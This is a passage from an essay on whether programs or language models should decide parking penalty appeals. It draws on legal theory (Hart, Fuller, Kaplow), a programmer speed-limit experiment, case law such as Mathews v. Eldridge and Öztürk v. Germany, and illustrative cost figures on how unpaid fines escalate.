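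Mitigating circumstances fall outside all nine grounds. An adjudicator once reduced a penalty to zero because of the appellant's situation, relying on the ground that the penalty "exceeded the amount applicable in the circumstances of the case". In *Regina (Westminster City Council) v Parking Adjudicator* (2002), Mr Justice Elias held that those words did not cover the appellant's personal circumstances. He was applying an older Act, but the 2022 regulations use the same phrase.

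An adjudicator could therefore accept everything said about the driver's father and still have to refuse the driver's appeal. She could only recommend that the council cancel the fine, and the council would have to give reasons if it refused.

### Hart's park and Kaplow's speed limit

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) gives the classic account of why even a plain rule doesn't settle every case. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. It plainly covers a car, but it isn't clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. He thought that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases around it. Logic cannot settle the debatable cases, because somebody first has to decide whether the word applies. In parking rules, "unloading" clearly covers a man carrying a fridge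 out of his car, but a man collecting a birthday cake is probably in the penumbra.

Lon Fuller, an American legal theorist, replied to Hart the same year in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*. His argument makes it harder to accept the division of labour that Hart's distinction suggests, with machines deciding core cases and people deciding those in the penumbra. He asked what should happen if local patriots wanted to mount a working Second World War truck in the park as a memorial. The truck fits any dictionary definition of a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule was meant to keep it out. For Fuller, an easy case is easy only because we already know what the rule is for. If he is right, a program that matches words to facts will sometimes decide core cases wrongly, and its output will not show the error. Traffic orders reduce the problem by listing exemptions, but only the ones their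 drafters thought of.

*Rules versus Standards* (1992), by the Harvard economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow, distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, as when they forbid driving above 55 miles an hour. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, gets its content afterwards, when someone decides whether a particular driver's speed was excessive. Rules cost more to write, but standards cost more each time someone has to apply them or predict how a court will. So if the same situation comes up thousands of times, it is cheaper to work out the answer once and write it down.

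Parking mostly fits Kaplow's case for rules. A council that limits loading to 40 minutes avoids repeated arguments about what time is reasonable. But a father's collapse during a fridge delivery may happen once in a decade, and nobody will write a rule for it. Kaplow also separated the choice between rules and standards from the question of complexity, since a rule can have fifty exceptions and a standard can be a single word. A machine applies fifty exceptions as easily as one, so councils that automate will probably be tempted to write longer rules. Longer rules are an improvement if councils choose the exceptions carefully, but they still won't cover cases that nobody foresaw.

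### The speed-limit experiment

Even a numerical rule leaves choices to the person who codes it. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013) with one of the simplest traffic rules, the speed limit. They recorded a car's speed throughout an hour-long commute and matched it with the speed limits along the route. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), 52 programmers then each wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets.

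The programmers were computer science students at West Point, the American military academy, and had two weeks. One group had to implement the letter of the law and another its intent. A third worked from a detailed specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked.

*Strict-ish liability*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, reports that the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit, even though they all had the same speeds and limits. The strictest issued more than 500 tickets for one hour's drive. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the letter-of-the-law programs in particular issued far more tickets than a police officer would. Programs written to the specification differed less from one another, but they still differed.

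Much of the spread came from choices the programmers had to make because a speed limit doesn't specify them. They had to decide whether ten minutes of continuous speeding is one offence or several hundred, which nobody had needed to settle before because a police officer with a speed gun takes one reading. They also had to decide whether to allow a few miles an hour of tolerance, as most officers do. Hills pushed the car over the limit even with the cruise control set exactly to it, so allowing some tolerance wasn't just a matter of generosity.

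The researchers asked the programmers afterwards whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own software. All said no except one, who said she would if she could write in a secret exemption for herself.

The experiment doesn't show that traffic rules can't be coded well. The participants were students with no legal training and no client to ask, and two of the three groups were deliberately given instructions with little detail. A council buying a real system would write a specification and test the result. But the choices in that specification are legal, and the researchers concluded that someone with rule-making authority should make them. For the same reason, they warned against leaving the coding to outside contractors.

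Loading bays involve many of these choices. A program must specify whether the officer's five minutes of observation start when she sees the car or when she enters its plate, and whether a van that leaves for two minutes and comes back begins a new stay. An officer settles these points on the spot, usually without realising she has made a choice.

Experienced programmers can run into this trouble too. Italy's electoral law consists largely of arithmetic instructions, yet *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) ran every admissible reading of it on data from the 2022 general election and found that the text does not settle which calculation to perform. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) collects mathematical faults in European traffic regulations and warns that some of them would have gone unnoticed even if lawmakers had drafted in something close to code. Coding a law does at least expose vague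 points, so a council that specified its loading rules for a program would probably understand them better, even if it never used the program.

### Two attempts to make the distinction a legal boundary

German law makes a version of this distinction. Since 2017, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment" in the matter.

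This does not quite confine machines to applying rules. German courts normally decide for themselves whether officials have applied a vague legal term correctly, and recognise a margin of assessment only in exceptional fields, such as the marking of examinations. A term like "adequate" would usually leave the authority no such margin. On its wording, then, section 35a bars machines from deciding the driver's plea about his father, but not necessarily from deciding the question about the sign. It would not govern his case anyway, because Germany treats parking violations as regulatory offences, which the Act leaves to a separate code.

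The German tax code uses a different test, which may be more useful for parking. Tax offices can assess a return automatically unless there is a reason for an official to look at it, such as the taxpayer having written something in a free-text box provided for that purpose. Taxpayers can therefore get an official to review their return by explaining what is unusual about it, without anyone having to classify the legal question first.

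In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court considered what counts as a decision. A taxpayer had received a letter from the tax office saying that a payment of about A$839,000 by a certain date would include the interest on his debt. He paid, but the office then said that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest. An official had typed details into a template system, which generated the letter, and had not seen the text before it went out.

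Two of the three judges in the Federal Court held that there had been no decision to let the taxpayer off the interest. They reasoned that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and no official had concluded that the interest should go. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to change as computers changed how governments make decisions, and that people should be able to rely on what an authority tells them.

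The taxpayer lost because of the majority's reasoning, even though it might seem to protect people from machines. Under that reasoning, an authority could enforce or disown a computer's output depending on whether it liked the result. The dissent seems better on this point, because a taxpayer who receives an official letter can't know what its sender was thinking.

In an English parking case, the same reasoning could have the opposite effect. If a court held that an automatic refusal did not count as considering the motorist's case, the council could miss its 56-day deadline without knowing it, and the motorist might win by default. This is a guess about how an English court would rule, but a council's lawyers would want an answer before it automated any decisions.

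### How discretion moves to the people who design the system

Legal boundaries of this sort rely on discretion staying where the statute put it. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, showed how it can move in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), a study of student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands. Officials had once decided each case using their own judgement. Later they filled in on-screen forms that steered them towards an answer. Eventually the computer handled ordinary cases from start to finish, and most of the remaining staff were designers, managers and people answering questions from the public.

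The discretion had passed to the people who turned the legislation into software. They decided what a vague term would mean for everyone, generally without meeting anyone affected. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) makes a similar point about developers, who gain the power to build their own interpretation of the law into their software. The software then applies that interpretation without leaving room to disagree about it.

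English councils turn discretion into rules without software. Ministers also turned leniency into a rule for everybody by allowing ten minutes' grace for overstaying in a bay under the general regulations. Cheshire East Council's *Mitigating circumstances for challenging a parking penalty* gives each type of excuse a code and says when the council may accept or reject it. Code MC1 covers motorists who became unwell while driving. The council may accept this if a health professional who treated the driver or passenger directly afterwards writes a formal letter saying that the condition prevented them from moving the car safely. In its *Penalty charge notice discretionary policy*, Southend-on-Sea City Council asks for a letter from a hospital or GP confirming a medical emergency, and doesn't accept appointment cards.

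The man with the fridge would do badly under a literal reading of either policy. He was not ill himself, so MC1 doesn't apply. If paramedics revived his father at home and left, he may have no hospital letter to send to Southend. A sensible officer would accept his phone's call log and perhaps a note from his sister.

Councils are supposed to leave room for judgement. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *London Borough of Barking & Dagenham (21 002 820)* cites guidance that an authority may cancel a penalty at any point, even when a contravention clearly took place. The authority should consider each case on its merits and be ready to depart from its own policies.

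The most revealing English example is the charging scheme for two toll bridges over the Mersey. Halton Borough Council hired a company, Emovis, to run the scheme and reply to people who objected to penalties. Emovis staff searched an online portal by keyword for the matching entry in the council's "Business Rules", which paired common objections with set outcomes. If a motorist said that congestion had made him think no charge applied, the outcome was "Reject". If a motorist complained of missing or misleading signs, staff checked whether this was a first crossing or a first penalty, then rejected the objection and added a standard paragraph about the signs.

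People did this work, but a program could easily have done it. The council described the rules as a "decision making tree" and said the staff made no qualitative decisions. If a case fitted no rule or seemed to need discretion, they had to refer it to an Escalation Panel that included a senior council manager.

Adjudicators held that applying the rules so rigidly did not count as considering what motorists had said. Mr Justice Fordham (2023) disagreed in *Halton Borough Council v Road User Charging Adjudicators*. English law forbids an authority to "fetter" its discretion, which means following a policy so rigidly that it won't listen to someone with something new to say. Fordham found that ready-made answers to familiar points are not unlawful in themselves. For example, the council can decide in advance how to answer a person who claims that being famous exempts him from the toll, because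 he has not said anything new.

He was less comfortable with the council's website. It told people that certain reasons, including inadequate signs, "will not be considered", and its buttons let them choose only one ground. He called both concerns fully justified, though neither decided the case. The fridge driver has three points to make, and a form like that would drop two of them before his objection reached any official or program.

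Fordham's ruling gives some support to automation because he accepted that a council can exercise much of its discretion in advance. But he also gave weight to the staff's ability to refer cases upwards, and a keyword search would not have flagged the fridge driver's letter for referral. It would have matched the word "sign", retrieved the paragraph about signs and left out his father. The motorist also had less protection than he might expect if staff considered an objection badly. On Fordham's reading, only a complete failure to consider it is a procedural impropriety, and so a ground of appeal, because the adjudicator looks at everything afresh. If the motorist relies on compelling reasons for cancelling the fine, though, the adjudicator can only make a recommendation.

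### When a machine can handle standards

A language model that accepts images can now look at the photograph of the tree, read the driver's letter and write a plausible opinion on whether the sign was adequate and whether he was still unloading. Until recently, programs couldn't apply standards like these, which was the practical reason for leaving them to people. That reason is now a weak basis for policy, although how often the model is right still needs testing.

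Kaplow expected lawmakers to write rules for common situations partly because judging each one separately is expensive. If language models make that judgement cheap, a council has less need to reduce every excuse to a code, and could simply ask whether the driver had a good reason. Drivers would then lose the benefit of a published list they can read before they park, and would have to guess how a model will assess their letter.

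The remaining objection concerns authority, and it applies more strongly to discretion than to standards. A tribunal can compare a model's assessment of a sign with those of several adjudicators. If the model agreed with them about as often as they agreed with one another, it would be hard to argue that it couldn't do the task. That kind of comparison can't settle whether the council should forgive the man whose father collapsed, because one officer could forgive him and another refuse, and both might act lawfully. Training a model on the council's past decisions would only reproduce the council's habits, which may be ungenerous. Because there is no correct answer to measure against, it matters who is entitled to choose and who is accountable for the choice.

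Junior officers have no special authority either. The council authorises them to act for it, gives them instructions and corrects their mistakes, and it could do the same with a model. This comparison is reasonable where the council has already adopted a policy. If councillors decide that a hospital letter about a close relative is enough to cancel a penalty, a model that cancels one on the basis of such a letter is carrying out their choice. But if nobody at the council has considered the situation, the comparison is poor, because the model is making the choice itself and there is no one who can be asked to explain it.

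A language model is therefore the better tool for understanding an unusual excuse, but there is a stronger case for letting a rule-based program that follows a published policy act on one. The model can work out from the letter what the driver is really asking for, the program can grant whatever leniency the council has promised in advance, and a person can consider anything else before the council refuses it. That person should probably work for the council. Fordham's judgment quotes statutory guidance that parking authorities in England should not contract out the consideration of formal representations. The guidance seems to be aimed at companies, but a supplier who sets a model's thresholds for leniency would be doing much the same job.

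The savings would depend on how many objections needed a person. In the Mersey litigation, the Escalation Panel dealt with three of the eleven test cases, but all eleven came from one determined motorist with a long list of legal arguments. A council could get a more useful figure by having its officers record, over a few months, which objections its written policy didn't answer.

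## Measuring the stakes, from a small sum to home and liberty

The more a person could lose from a wrong decision, the more human attention the case should also get. Few people would want a High Court judge to spend a day on a £35 penalty, or a clerk to spend one minute deciding whether a family loses its home. Proposals to let machines decide parking cases generally rely on this proportionality argument, but their supporters seldom explain how to measure the loss.

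### The three factors in Mathews v. Eldridge

The US Supreme Court gave the argument its best-known legal form in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A state agency had decided that George Eldridge was no longer disabled, and the government stopped his disability benefits. He could have a hearing only afterwards, and people in his position waited more than a year for the result. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before the benefits stopped.

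The Court disagreed. It held that judges should weigh three factors when deciding how much procedure the government owes someone. The first is the private interest at stake. The second is the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong decision, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk. The third is the public interest, including the money and staff time the safeguard would use.

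Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before officials could cut off welfare payments. The Court treated Eldridge differently partly because welfare goes only to people with almost nothing to live on, while disability benefits don't depend on financial need. It also thought his kind of case suited a decision on paper, since doctors' reports usually settle it, whereas welfare decisions often depend on whether officials believe the claimant. By that reasoning, the man with the fridge needs a human judge more than the driver with the wrong plate does, because he may have only his word as evidence, while the driver has a bank statement.

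The Court found the risk of error hard to measure. Eldridge's supporters pointed out that 58.6% of one group of appealed decisions were reversed. The rate fell to 3.3% when calculated from all denials, excluding mistakes the agency had corrected on a fairly quick second look. The Court treated such statistics as relevant but not decisive. London's parking figures are just as ambiguous, because 45% of appeals succeed but successful appeals amount to only about 0.2% of all notices.

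### A formula for a person's time

Richard Posner, then chief judge of the federal appeal court in Chicago and a leading theorist of law and economics, applied the three factors to parking in *Ada Van Harken v. City of Chicago* (1997). Chicago had moved parking tickets out of the criminal process. The city hired part-time lawyers at $35 an hour to hear motorists' objections, and the written ticket replaced the officer's testimony. Motorists sued, arguing among other things that the officer should have to attend and answer questions.

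To weigh the request, Posner started with the average fine, which was $55. He supposed that the chance of a wrong finding against a motorist was 5% and that the officer's attendance would halve it. Attendance would then save an innocent motorist $1.38 on average and take about two hours of police time per case. He admitted that his calculations were "inexact, to say the least", but the gap was so wide that better figures would hardly have mattered, and the motorists lost.

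The same reasoning works for any kind of human consideration. Let C be the cost of having a person consider a case, d the amount by which this lowers the chance of a wrong decision, and L the loss that a wrong decision causes. The person's time is worth paying for when

C < d × L

The break-even loss is therefore C divided by d. Suppose, with invented figures, that having someone consider a case properly costs £40 and lowers the chance of error by 5 percentage points, so d is 0.05. Considering twenty cases then costs £800 and prevents one error on average. If that error would have led to a £100 fine, the public has spent £800 to save someone £100. If it would have made a family lose its home, a loss we value at £50,000, each £40 spent prevents an expected loss of £2,500.

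The threshold moves a long way when the cost or the quality of the human work changes, as these further invented figures show.

| Who considers the case | C | d | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adjudicator reads the whole file | £40 | 0.05 | £800 |
| A council officer reads the motorist's letter | £5 | 0.05 | £100 |
| An officer reads only letters that a program has flagged as unusual | £5 | 0.20 | £25 |
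| An officer approves draft refusals almost unread | £1 | 0.001 | £1,000 |

A sum can therefore be too small to justify an adjudicator but large enough to justify a junior officer. Of the options in the table, an officer who barely looks at the case costs the least but is the worst value for money.

English councils' published figures don't reveal d, which could be negative if people overrule correct machine decisions more often than wrong ones. *475,106 Mistakes* (Henricks, Poulos and colleagues, 2022) describes the case of Mia Wills, a Chicago hospital worker who parked beside a school in a space closed to her on school days. She got a $100 ticket on 25 June 2019, four days after term ended. She sent photographs of the sign and explained that it was the summer holiday, but a human hearing officer still found against her, a mistake that a program with the school calendar would have avoided.

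Wills then learned that an appeal would cost $367. The city backed down only after a television station took up her case. Posner had already called Chicago's court appeal "illusory" in 1997, when filing cost $200 and no fine could exceed $100. An appeal that costs more than the fine cannot correct mistakes for anyone who is thinking about money, though defenders of a cheap first decision often rely on appeals to do that.

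### What £100 means to different people

Posner measured the motorist's loss by the size of the fine, but the same sum can be a nuisance to one driver and a week's food to another. According to an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, a $175 fine readily deters someone in poverty, while it might take a six-figure fine to deter a wealthy person. Finland and Switzerland base some fines on what the offender can pay, and in 2002 a Finnish driver got a speeding ticket for €116,000.

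The formula can be adjusted by multiplying the loss by a weight. If a pound matters five times as much to someone with no savings (another invented figure), her £100 fine counts as £500. That is still below the £800 threshold for an adjudicator, but a £170 debt would count as £850 and cross it. Choosing the weight is a moral judgement, so two councils using the same formula could draw the line in different places.

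Eldridge's own case shows the risk of measuring a loss by the average member of a group. The majority reasoned that procedures should fit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", and that disabled workers could often fall back on savings, relatives or other public support. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed to evidence that Eldridge had already lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession, and that he, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed.

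The majority was right that a government can't design a separate procedure for each person. But disability officials knew something about the people they dealt with, while a parking department has only a number plate and an address. Unless someone asks the owner whether she can afford the fine, a system that sorts cases by the sum at stake will treat her as the average motorist, and the people it misjudges will be those with the least money.

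### How an unpaid charge grows

The sum on the notice may also grow. Rafal Goral, a refinery worker from Essex, drove to Newquay in August 2023 and used a car park run by a private company, Smart Parking. UNN's *A man won a three-year dispute over a parking fine* reports that he received a £100 charge because he had paid 16 minutes after driving in. He said he had queued, found the machine wouldn't take his card and then struggled to set up a payment app on a poor connection. By January 2024 a debt collector wanted £170. When a court hearing was due in October 2026, the claim had reached about £300.

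Attack of the Fanboy's *How did ChatGPT help a man fight a parking fine?* reports Smart Parking's claim that the machines had worked that day and that Goral paid for four hours but stayed eleven minutes longer. The company dropped the case on 25 September 2026, before any judge heard it, so nobody has decided who was right. By then the sum at stake had tripled, though the dispute was still about a few minutes in a car park.

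A council penalty can grow faster. The early steps below come from Southend City Council's *What happens if the PCN remains unpaid?*, and the fees enforcement agents can add come from the UK Government's *Taking Control of Goods (Miscellaneous Amendments) Regulations 2026*, which raised them from 1 May.

| Stage | Added | Total owed |
|---|---|---|
| Motorist pays early, at half price | | £35 |
| Full penalty | | £70 |
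| Charge certificate | 50% | £105 |
| Council registers the debt | £11 | £116 |
| Enforcement agent takes on the case | £79 | £195 |
| Agent visits the home | £247 | £442 |
| Agent takes goods to sell | £116 | £558 |

The last total is about sixteen times the first, for the same act of parking. The motorist also cannot easily reopen the argument. Southend tells drivers they cannot challenge the fine after it issues the charge certificate. After registration, Hounslow Council's *Penalty charge notice (PCN) appeal process* gives them 21 days to pay or return a statement on one of a few listed grounds.

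The enforcement industry has a fair reply. The agents' trade body, CIVEA, says in *Enforcement is the last resort for unpaid traffic penalties* that a motorist receives six letters over five months before a council can request a warrant. Most people can stop the penalty growing by paying or appealing in time. The Ministry of Justice defends effective enforcement as part of the rule of law, and without it people who pay promptly would subsidise those who never do.

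But letters don't help someone who has moved house or is too ill or frightened to open them. The growth also puts pressure on people who believe they are innocent. RMF24's *ChatGPT zamiast prawnika. Tak 45-latek wygrał spór o mandat* reports that Smart Parking offered to settle with Goral for £60. A person who cared only about money would have weighed £60 now against a risk of £300 later, and whether he had broken the rules would have been only part of the calculation.

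An average can hide rare but severe losses. Suppose that nine out of ten motorists whom a machine wrongly refuses simply pay the £70, and the tenth ends up owing £442. The average loss is about £107, which still looks small. In Chicago's records, Henricks and colleagues found that as many as 22% of mistaken tickets attracted late penalties, which double the fine, and linked 2,313 mistaken tickets, about one in 205, to a bankruptcy. If we price a bankruptcy at $50,000 and blame it entirely on the ticket, those few cases add about $243 to the average loss from a mistaken ticket, more than three times the roughly $75 at issue in an ordinary one. That overstates the effect, because people who go bankrupt usually have other debts. Still, counting only the fine could leave out most of the harm.

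This supports limiting how much the debt can grow, which a council or Parliament could do without employing anyone, and having a person look at the case later. It does not justify spending £40 on every new objection. At the £70 stage, a £40 check is worth its cost only if it lowers the chance of error by at least 57 percentage points. Just before an agent's visit would take the debt to £442, the check needs to lower that chance by only 9 points, and far fewer cases get that far. The 2026 regulations leave some time for this later check, because agents must now give 14 days' notice instead of seven, or 28 if a debt adviser asks.

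### One mistake in thousands of cases

Sorting cases by their individual stakes also misses errors that repeat across many cases. Henricks and colleagues compared nearly 3.6 million Chicago tickets, of seven types, with the city's own records of street-cleaning schedules, permit zones, snow routes and registered events. They concluded that officials had issued 13.2% of the tickets when or where the restriction did not apply. Some of these drivers may still have owed something, since the total includes 38,292 tickets that charged the higher city-centre rate for an expired meter outside the centre. But two thirds of the errors were street-cleaning tickets, often issued on a day or at an hour with no scheduled cleaning.

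Drivers contested only 7% of the mistaken tickets. Each loss was small enough for most people to put up with, but the city collected $27.5 million from the tickets and was owed another $8 million. People made these mistakes, and the researchers found them by matching databases, which supports using programs as a check. But programs also make mistakes, and these spread widely. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a faulty calculation to claim welfare debts from hundreds of thousands of people.

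When a faulty rule repeats the same error, the loss should be totalled across everyone it affects. Suppose a rule wrongly costs 10,000 motorists £70 each. No single refusal justifies £40 of an adjudicator's time, but together the refusals cost motorists £700,000, and a person could read a random sample of 200 for £8,000. If the faulty rule caused even one refusal in twenty, the sample would almost certainly include several. The proportionality argument can therefore justify deciding individual cases without a person, but it can't justify removing human review altogether.

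An error can also hit the same person repeatedly. An unpaid penalty for London's ultra-low emission zone rises to £270, according to TfL's *Enforcement process*. A driver whose car is wrongly listed as too polluting can get a penalty for every day she drives in the zone. If she didn't deal with the letters, one wrong database entry could cost her £1,350 over a working week. A system that assessed each notice separately would treat them as five small cases.

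Somebody other than the parking department should estimate d and L, because an authority that issues fines gains from its own mistakes. In *Mathews*, the public interest mainly meant saving money on hearings and on benefits for people who might not qualify, but mistaken fines also bring in revenue. *When Turnips Bleed*, a 2025 study of ticket debt in Chicago, reports that revenue from fines and fees in the United States rose from $2.5 billion in 1977 to $14.6 billion in 2017, adjusted for inflation. Posner thought politics would restrain a greedy city, because drivers vote and because fining people at random removes their reason to park legally. That restraint works only if drivers notice the mistakes, and in Chicago most of them simply paid.

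### The wrong of being wrongly blamed

Some philosophers think that a wrongful finding does harm that a refund cannot undo. In *Principle, Policy, Procedure* (1981), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished the "bare harm" of a punishment, such as lost money or freedom, from the "moral harm" of suffering it unjustly. A guilty and an innocent driver who each pay £70 suffer the same bare harm, but only the innocent driver suffers moral harm.

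Dworkin argued that people are entitled to procedures that give moral harm its proper weight, and the same weight for everyone. He did not conclude that everyone is entitled to the most accurate procedure money can buy, since a community may prefer to spend some of the money on hospitals or roads. A government could accept this argument and still use machines for parking cases, but it couldn't treat injustice to a company as serious and injustice to a motorist as trivial.

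In the formula, moral harm would be an extra amount added to L. It would have to be worth £700 to bring a £100 fine up to the invented £800 threshold. Goral might have valued it that highly. TechRadar's *‘I did it all with the help of AI’* quotes him as saying that he could afford to pay, but "it is about the principle". People who think they are right but pay the discounted fine anyway seem to value vindication at less than £35 plus the trouble of writing a letter.

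Moral harm probably also varies with the reason for losing. A parking penalty carries little blame, since the owner is normally liable, whoever parked. Being disbelieved is worse. The man with the fridge loses only an argument about a sign if the council tells him that the restriction applied at 14:07, but if it says it doesn't accept that his father collapsed, it has more or less called him a liar. Requiring a person to make refusals that reject the motorist's account as untrue would cost fairly little, because they arise only when the motorist's honesty is in question.

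### From a fine to prison

The consequences of an unpaid fine depend much more on enforcement law than on the original sum. English council penalties normally put only the motorist's property at risk, and nobody goes to prison simply for failing to pay. Bailiffs can take goods, possibly including the car. Councils could then use other county court methods, such as securing the debt against a home, but CPAG, a child poverty charity, says that in practice they seem to leave the warrant with the bailiffs until it expires after twelve months.

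A private parking operator that wins in court gets a county court judgment against the driver, whereas TfL points out that the order for recovery on a public penalty is not a county court judgment. If the driver doesn't pay within a month, the judgment normally stays on a public register for six years, where lenders can see it. Goral's £300 dispute could therefore have made it harder for him to get a mortgage, although no public authority was involved.

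Criminal fines carry the greatest risk. A fixed penalty for speeding is usually £100, about the same as a parking charge, but it also brings three penalty points, and a driver who collects twelve within three years normally loses her licence temporarily. If she is convicted and doesn't pay the court's fine, magistrates can eventually send her to prison. The Magistrates' Courts Act 1980 generally requires them first to look into her means and find that she wilfully refused or culpably neglected to pay. European human rights law can count even a minor fine as criminal whatever national law calls it, but whether non-payment can lead to prison matters more in measuring the stakes.

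The United States has a similar safeguard on paper. Danny Bearden, a Georgia man on probation for burglary and receiving stolen property, had to pay $750 in fines and restitution. He borrowed the first $200, then lost his job and could not find another. A court revoked his probation and sent him to prison. In *Bearden v. Georgia* (1983), the Supreme Court held that before imprisoning someone for not paying, a judge must ask why they have not paid. If the person has genuinely tried to pay, the judge must consider other punishments before prison.

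The Justice Department's 2015 report on Ferguson, Missouri, showed how a city could jail people over small fines. One woman received two tickets and a $151 fine, plus fees, for parking illegally in 2007. She was poor and sometimes homeless, and she missed several payments and court dates. The court treated each missed payment or court date as a new offence, added fines and issued warrants. At one point it returned part payments of $25 and $50 because it would accept only the full amount. By the end of 2014 she had been arrested twice, spent six days in jail and paid $550, and she still owed $541.

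Even if a machine had decided the original parking case perfectly, she would still have gone to jail. Missed deadlines led almost automatically to the later steps that put her there, and the inquiry that *Bearden* required did not protect her.

*Bearden* is still the governing precedent, but it restricts only imprisonment for non-payment, not other penalties. According to LexPlug's *Van Harken v. City of Chicago Case Brief*, the ordinance Posner upheld allowed the city to immobilise a car after five unpaid tickets, and a driver with ten could lose her licence. Somebody who needs to drive to work may then lose the job, or drive anyway and risk arrest. Posner's $55 figure for the average loss included none of this. Illinois stopped suspending licences over unpaid parking tickets in 2020, but states still differ on whether people can lose the right to drive over court debt. An American city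 therefore needs to check what its own state does to people who don't pay before it adopts an English judgement that parking cases are low-stakes.

### Four places to draw the line

Legislators need a line that officials can apply without working through the formula each time. The obvious candidates are a cap on the sum in dispute, a ban on machine decisions that could lead to custody, a requirement that the decision be reversible, and a list of interests that only a person may decide about. Briggs offers such a list in his guess that taxpayers would want a human judge when their liberty, home, access to children, or financial ruin or bankruptcy was at stake. The table applies each line to five decisions, using an invented cap of £500.

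| Decision | Cap of £500 | No route to custody | Reversible | Briggs's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing an objection to a £70 council penalty | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Sending bailiffs to collect that penalty | Machine | Machine | Person | Person, if it could ruin her |
| Fining a driver £100 for speeding | Machine | Person | Machine, unless she loses her licence | Person |
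| Evicting a tenant over £400 of rent | Machine | Machine | Person | Person |
| Deciding a £20,000 invoice dispute between two large companies | Person | Machine | Machine | Machine |

The cap gives the worst results. It lets AI decide the tenant's eviction but reserves a judge for two companies that could easily bear the loss. However, anybody can apply it, since the sum is written on the claim. A legislature that wanted a cap for this reason should at least apply it to the most the case could cost. The council penalty could cost £558, so it would fall outside a £500 cap.

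Excluding cases that could lead to custody is nearly as easy, because a lawyer can check the statutes once for a whole class of disputes. This rule keeps out the speeding fine and protects the interest that people value most, but it does nothing for the tenant. It is also less clear if indirect routes to custody count. In a state that suspends licences for unpaid tickets, a parking case can lead to jail in three or four steps, so someone has to decide how many steps make the risk too remote to count.

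Reversibility is a more thorough test, provided that it means restoring the person's situation and not only their money. The Supreme Court reasoned that Eldridge's only interest was in uninterrupted income, because he would get full back payment if he won. But a cheque a year later would not have returned his house. A council penalty passes the test at an early stage, since the council can refund £70. Once bailiffs have sold the car, a refund may come too late to save the owner's job. An authority can make more decisions reversible by reopening them on request and refunding the later fees as well as the penalty.

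Briggs's list comes closest to what people fear from a court, but he calls the threshold for needing a person "hard-to-define" and expects it may shift. Financial ruin is on the list, but nobody can identify it from the claim alone. A £442 debt ruins very few people, and the parking department doesn't know who they are. The list also omits some serious losses, such as a driver's livelihood or a migrant's right to stay in the country.

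His reasons also apply to cases that his list leaves out. He suggests that people are at least better than robots at equity and mercy. If so, a person should answer the fridge driver's plea about his father, even though the penalty threatens neither his home nor his liberty. Small stakes are a good reason to let a machine check whether someone paid for parking, but a weaker reason to let it refuse mercy, which may be all the motorist is asking for.

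For most other purposes, Briggs's list and the reversibility test work well together, as long as officials apply them to the worst realistic outcome for someone who doesn't pay. In England, a machine could then give the first answer to an objection to a £70 penalty, unless it was a plea for mercy, but a person would have to review the case before bailiffs were sent. Councils now do roughly the opposite. An officer reads the objection to the £70 penalty, and nobody has to look at the case again before it becomes a debt of £442.

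## What the law allows a machine to decide

A council that wanted a program to answer routine objections would first have to find out whether the law allows this. Its lawyers would probably start with human rights law, because it can limit what a country lets machines decide even when its parliament approves. They would then check data protection law and, in the European Union, the AI Act.

### Whether a parking penalty is a criminal charge

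Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone the right to a fair hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law". It applies to criminal charges and to decisions about a person's civil rights and obligations. The Human Rights Act 1998 gives effect to it in the UK.

A private parking charge is a claim under a contract, so Article 6 plainly covers it. It is less clear whether a council's penalty counts as civil under Article 6. English law calls it civil, but the motorist owes it to a public authority, and the European Court of Human Rights doesn't treat every such debt as a civil obligation (it excludes ordinary tax, for example). The motorist's safer argument is that the penalty amounts to a criminal charge.

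The European Court of Human Rights decides whether an offence is criminal using the Engel criteria, which come from a 1976 case about Dutch conscripts punished for breaches of military discipline. If national law classifies the offence as criminal, the court treats it as criminal. Otherwise, either the nature of the offence or the severity of the maximum penalty can be enough to make it criminal.

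The leading case on small traffic fines began when Abdulbaki Öztürk, a Turkish man living in Germany, drove into a parked car and was fined 60 marks. He objected, dropped the objection, and was billed for the court's interpreter. Anyone facing a criminal charge can have a free interpreter, so the dispute depended on whether such a small fine was criminal. Germany had moved these offences out of its criminal law. Its government pointed out that they carried little moral blame and that the authorities issued about five million fines a year, plus more than 15 million warnings that carried a small payment. About 43% of the traffic offences involved stopping or parking.

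In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Öztürk because the rule he broke applied to all road users and the fine was meant to punish and deter. The court held that this was enough for the right to a fair trial to apply, however small the fine, because a state could otherwise escape that right by renaming its offences. One dissenting judge thought that Germany had good reasons for reclassifying petty traffic offences and doubted that they need the guarantees of a criminal trial.

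An English penalty charge notice seems similar, because it applies to anyone who parks and councils use it to deter. It would therefore probably count as a criminal charge under the Convention, although the motorist gets no criminal record. This isn't certain, since the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the Convention* (2025) lists traffic offences punishable by fines among those that may qualify, but cites a 2021 decision about Croatia as a contrast.

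### A €15 fine with no court behind it

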